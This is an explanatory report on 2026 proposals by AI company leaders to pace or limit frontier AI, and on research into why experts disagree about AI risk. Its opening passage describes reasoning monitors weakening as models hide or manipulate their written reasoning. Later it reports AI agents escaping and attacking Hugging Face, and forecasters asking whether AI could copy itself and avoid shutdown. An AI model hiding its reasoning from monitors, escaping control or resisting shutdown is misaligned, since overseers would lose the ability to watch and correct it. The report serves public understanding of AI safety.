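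Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tries to reward only the results, not the reasoning. A model then has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, so people can look for them there. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and trainers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

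He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His main argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI.

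This position is consistent. A fisherman can support a quota for everyone and keep fishing until there is one, because if he stopped alone he would lose his living and hardly help the fish. But a leading AI company has more influence than one fisherman, because its progress is part of the reason its rivals hurry.

### What do Amodei and Altman propose?

Amodei's opinion of slowing down has changed since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the pause proposed that year made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that current models offered plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

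According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder considered pacing urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted outside evaluators working within every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Since laws take time, he thought companies should also set voluntary standards in the meantime.

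On 30 November Amodei asked for a law, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states mustn't build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the powers Amodei would give regulators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the leading companies' models, and regulators could block a model's release, its use inside the company or its training. They could also stop models from passing certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, though Amodei didn't specify the levels. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one,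 except for safety work.

A fixed wait would slow an intelligence explosion much more than it would slow ordinary progress. Suppose a company needs six months to build each model with help from the last one. A 90-day wait would stretch that to about nine months. If AI later cut the building time to one week, the company could build 52 models a year without the rule but fewer than four with it. The rule would work only if inspectors could tell exempt safety research from work that makes models more capable. Pachocki says the two have usually advanced together, which suggests that this would be difficult.

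Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" if doing so would cost people control of the future. They want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it.

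Altman admitted that this wasn't a natural position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In its post, the company also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

### How would anyone measure the limit?

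OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model did as well as if it had picked at random from four words each time.

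Pachocki had suggested the idea in an essay on 22 November. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he asked companies to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. He accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because those scores come from its internal code.

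Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word. AI passed people on this measure years ago without becoming superintelligent. Perplexity may help to rank models, but it can't measure how far ahead of humanity they are.

### Is this relinquishment?

OpenAI's promise amounts to relinquishment only if building superintelligence would mean surrendering control. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also sets conditions, but it would forbid superintelligence until they were met. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies could keep making AI more capable up to a limit that would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. If the limit always rose before companies reached it, it would never stop them. Sanders and Casar's bill would rule this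 out by making the ban permanent.

Constantin notes that OpenAI's post also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts OpenAI's proposal with Amodei's plan, which relies on law instead of an agreement between companies. Amodei rejects a halt more firmly than Altman does, but his plan could stop a particular model because someone outside the company would have the power to forbid it.

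OpenAI has changed its position less than it might seem. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company denied that stopping the development of AGI forever was "possible or desirable". It now accepts that it might never build superintelligence. This is a real change, but superintelligence is a more powerful kind of AI than AGI. OpenAI has also become vaguer about enforcement since May 2023, when it suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world might agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI's capabilities. It also expected a need for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

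### Are the companies serving themselves?

Andreessen complained in 2023 that some of the people warning about AI were CEOs who would make more money behind regulatory barriers. Critics with very different politics now make similar accusations. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. A rule that slows every company equally protects whoever is ahead. If Anthropic leads by four months, a 90-day wait for everyone would preserve that lead.

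Anthropic says it has made sacrifices. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and plans to move more than 100 others. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where it said the reason was to protect its model from theft, which is a commercial motive as well as a safety measure. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning newspapers reported the delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

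The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay was real, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But it doesn't show that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic released new versions of two of its most powerful models on 9 November, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer earlier in the year, from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Four months is a long time in this industry, so that decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay.

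OpenAI's evidence is its pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models at what it calls "a real competitive cost". The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had also told a quarter of its product engineers to pause their usual work and concentrate on security. These measures must have been expensive. But OpenAI took them after its own systems had escaped, and a company in that position might have had to stop for legal or commercial reasons even if it didn't care about superintelligence.

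Amodei and Altman can be sincere about the danger and also profit from the remedies they propose, so their motives matter less than who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's plan has so far given nobody the power to stop the company. Amodei asks for rules that would let regulators block his own company's models but exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the charge that he wants to keep competitors out.

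Some critics believe Amodei is sincere but think he asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz examines Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, and that the world is getting them in exchange for a faster race to superintelligence.

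### What would they do alone?

Many of these people are hard to classify because "What should be done?" can mean either what they want everyone to do or what they will do themselves if others refuse.

| Person | If everyone took part | If rivals carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Stop | Refuse to build it, and campaign for a ban |
| Demis Hassabis | Pause | Keep building |
| Pachocki | Slow down until people can monitor AI reliably | Keep building, with some voluntary slowdowns |
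| Amodei | Slow down, but don't stop | Keep building, with some delays |
| Guillaume Verdon | Speed up | Speed up |

Hassabis is close to Yudkowsky in the middle column but much closer to Verdon in the last. A reporter who asked him only about a worldwide pause might take him for an ally of the protesters outside his office, but the protesters judge him by what his company does without a pause.

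## What explains who takes which side?

Skeptics often say believers in the singularity have found a substitute for heaven, and believers say skeptics can't face the truth. Researchers who tested a simpler explanation found that surprisingly little of the disagreement comes from the two sides knowing different facts or not having listened to each other.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why informed people disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who feared AI and 11 who didn't. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Both groups read, made forecasts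 and argued online for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
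| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics barely changed their estimates. Six people in the concerned group lowered theirs, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

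Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century, so the skeptics accepted that machines could outdo people at most work. But they expected AI to take much longer to become far better than humans at everything, thought it less likely to develop goals that would lead to extinction, and had more faith in society's response. They also thought killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly report that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress.

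A low estimate of the risk didn't always mean a relaxed attitude. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of most people dying as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

### How much depends on facts we will soon know?

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's near-term effects on the economy, though much debated in public, seemed to matter even less.

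This measure makes the skeptics look more stubborn than they were. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1 per cent and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. Their estimate rises to about 1 per cent, which hardly changes a gap of 25 points. But a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 9 per cent, and a third to 50 per cent. Several events could therefore narrow the gap far more than the effect of the best single question suggests. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was the kind of demonstration these skeptics had wanted, although it is easier for an AI system to escape from a test than to survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

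Much of the remaining disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned came from their wider outlooks. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both observations are correct, and events by 2030 are unlikely to settle which is the better guide to AI. The concerned were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics, like Steven Pinker, considered a poor way to predict the future.

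Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That could be conformity, but the institute thinks people would more likely take such a change as a sign of new evidence. Either way, people who trust different peers may keep disagreeing even when they see the same news.

### Have events changed minds where argument didn't?

The institute had seen the same stalemate in a larger, 169-person tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters in that tournament gave a 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and experts gave 12 per cent.

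Nobody can yet use short-run forecasting scores to decide whose long-run fears to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI. On average, they had given a 24.6 per cent chance to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks, while superforecasters had given it 9.7 per cent. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

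Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a smaller disaster. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, while experts put it at 62 per cent.

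This convergence is between two kinds of forecaster, so it doesn't show that the most and least worried people have moved closer together. The panel's experts come from across industry, universities and government, whereas the institute chose the concerned group of 2023 because of their fears. The camps may also be less distinct than public debates suggest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the panel, attributes only about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement among them, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

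### Are the skeptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control.

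Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21 per cent of his respondents knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

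But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. The link is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Field tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning people a short text, such as Bill Joy's essay, a passage by Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions. A few minutes' reading might be too little, but the institute's skeptics spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds either.

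The clusters overlap too. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than Yudkowsky claims.

### Do they want different things?

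*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many well-known researchers and executives. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The study then compared each optimist's argument about existential risk with each pessimist's, more than 9,000 pairs in all, to find where they disagreed.

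| Type of premise | Share of the arguments | Share of the root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers often discussed current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both considered extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of good AIs could recover from the failure of a bad one.

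Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could easily miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted. The method also found value conflicts where one would expect them, such as in the debate about AI companions. Value judgements made up a third of all disagreements in that debate, because people disagreed about whether an artificial friend counts as a friend.

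The study covers disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but values matter more to disagreement about what to do about it. Two people who agree on the risk can still disagree about a pause if only one of them gives weight to future generations.

Koçak and colleagues don't try to explain why a speaker finds one causal story more believable than another. *Why do we need social singularity?* treats the public dispute partly as a competition between pictures of what AI is and what it means for society. Each camp has its own theories about where the other's picture comes from.

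### Is it a religion?

Showing where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. A skeptic would commit it by arguing that Kurzweil is afraid of dying, so the singularity won't happen, and a believer by arguing that skeptics can't bear the thought of humans losing first place, so the singularity will happen.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison with faith in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read the popular books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, believers expect to escape a flawed world for a perfect one, where they will live forever in new and better bodies. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod had already joked about "the Rapture for nerds" in 1998, referring to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to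 heaven before the end. In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, traced these hopes to more varied sources, including Enlightenment ideas of progress and the early science of computing as well as Christianity.

The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence about what causes the belief. People also used apocalyptic language to describe nuclear weapons, which are real. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues provided better evidence in 2018, when they found that people who were more anxious about death were more accepting of uploading minds into computers. Kurzweil has also said that he hopes to use AI to recreate his father, who died in 1970. So fear of death probably attracts some people to the singularity, although approving of a technology is different from predicting it.

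If fear of death also shaped the forecasts, forecasters would tend to put the singularity just within their own lifetimes. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed this pattern among colleagues who hoped to upload their minds. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on 95 published predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of it. Instead, more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the forecaster's age, which is a good reason to distrust the dates.

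The religious explanation also accounts for hope about the singularity much better than fear of it. Someone who wanted comfort would be unlikely to choose Yudkowsky's view, in which everyone dies and there is no afterlife.

### Is it an ideology with a bad ancestry?

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe, the rationalists here are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, and longtermists think that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of utopia, and that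 they inherited from eugenics the aim of perfecting humanity and the habit of ranking people by intelligence.

Some of the links are easy to document. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Money from these circles also helped build the AI industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic.

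This is good evidence that the movements influenced who built AI and what they hoped it would do, but it doesn't bear on whether AI can improve itself. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics and were all committed eugenicists, yet their methods still work, and Field used Pearson's correlation coefficient in his survey. Such origins do give people a reason to check whether old prejudices still shape present aims, including judgments about whose lives are worth improving.

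The theory is also poor at predicting which side people take. Yudkowsky has belonged to several of these movements, and so have people who want AI built as soon as possible. In a 2023 essay, the technoprogressive James Hughes and Eli Sennesh likened the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory. Most members of the public who expect superhuman AI have probably never heard of the Extropians.

Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can say what tests would show that a system meant to do everything is safe. This argument doesn't depend on history or on any view about eugenics, and many relinquishment advocates would agree with it.

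### Does it serve someone's interests?

Interests can change what people believe as well as what they say. In an experiment reported in 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same documents from an accident case and randomly assigned them to act for the victim or the defendant. They then offered a bonus for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. On average, those acting for the victim guessed over $14,000 more than those acting for the defendant.

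Billions of dollars probably have such an effect on AI companies. In Field's survey, industry workers were the most likely to think that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Safety researchers, whose jobs exist because of that risk, were by far the least likely. But the survey included only about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, and people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe.

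Another weakness of explaining beliefs by interests is that AI companies have reasons to say opposite things. Talk of superintelligence attracts investors and makes a product sound powerful, while doubt about it may keep regulators away. Greed could explain either statement, so it doesn't explain why one executive talks up superintelligence and another doubts it.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the researcher Seth Baum examined the motives for doubt about superintelligence. He noted that tobacco companies had delayed regulation for decades by making the science look unsettled, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. Baum thought the same tactic would work well for AI, since the subject is uncertain and honest skeptics are easy to quote. But he judged that the skepticism of the time was mostly honest intellectual debate.

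Baum's warning has only partly come true. The industry now has far more money at stake and far more laws to fight, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public that superintelligence is coming and dangerous. Tobacco executives didn't warn the public about cigarettes that way. Baum's comparison to the tobacco industry fits better when investors or politicians who stand to gain from fast growth call the danger imaginary. Even then, David Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns is no weaker because a lobbyist quotes it.

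### Is doubt a form of denial?

David Wood has written about "the denial of the Singularity", which he compares to the way people avoid thinking about their own deaths. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay by someone worried about AI, offers a less dramatic explanation. It suggests that many AI researchers assume things will turn out well by default and see no need to act until overwhelming evidence proves otherwise, even though they have no firm belief that superintelligence is far off or safe.

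Both accounts seem plausible for people who have never thought much about the matter, but they describe the institute's skeptics poorly. Those skeptics read about extinction for weeks, could state the other side's case and told researchers what would change their minds, and someone in denial would be unlikely to volunteer for that.

People who call skepticism "denial" also assume that the danger is already known, as it is with smoking. Researchers haven't established that superintelligence is coming soon, so a person can doubt it because the arguments seem weak. If they had, the doubt might need a psychological explanation. Skeptics make the same mistake when they attribute a believer's forecast to fear of death before showing that the forecast is unreasonable.

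### When does a motive matter?

A speaker's motive matters most when other people can't check the claim. Anyone can check Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing, so it doesn't matter that he hopes to live forever. Motive matters more when AI companies describe their unreleased models, because outsiders can't check most of what they say.

Suppose you think a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and the company announces that it is safe. An honest company would say this about 95 per cent of safe models and, because tests can miss dangers, about 10 per cent of dangerous ones. The announcement should then raise your confidence that the model is safe from 50 to about 90 per cent. If commercial pressure would lead the company to say the same about 60 per cent of dangerous models, your confidence should rise only to about 61 per cent. The commercial motive makes the announcement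 much weaker evidence of safety, but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Jakub Pachocki admitted a weakness in his own company's safety work when he wrote that OpenAI's way of monitoring its models was becoming less reliable. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company, which suggests that employees who stay may be holding something back.

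Motives also influence which facts people publish. A company can run ten tests and publish only the three most flattering results without lying about any of them, and a reader who checks those three will find nothing wrong. Campaigners can do the same with polls. An outside evaluator can correct for this only by seeing all the results.
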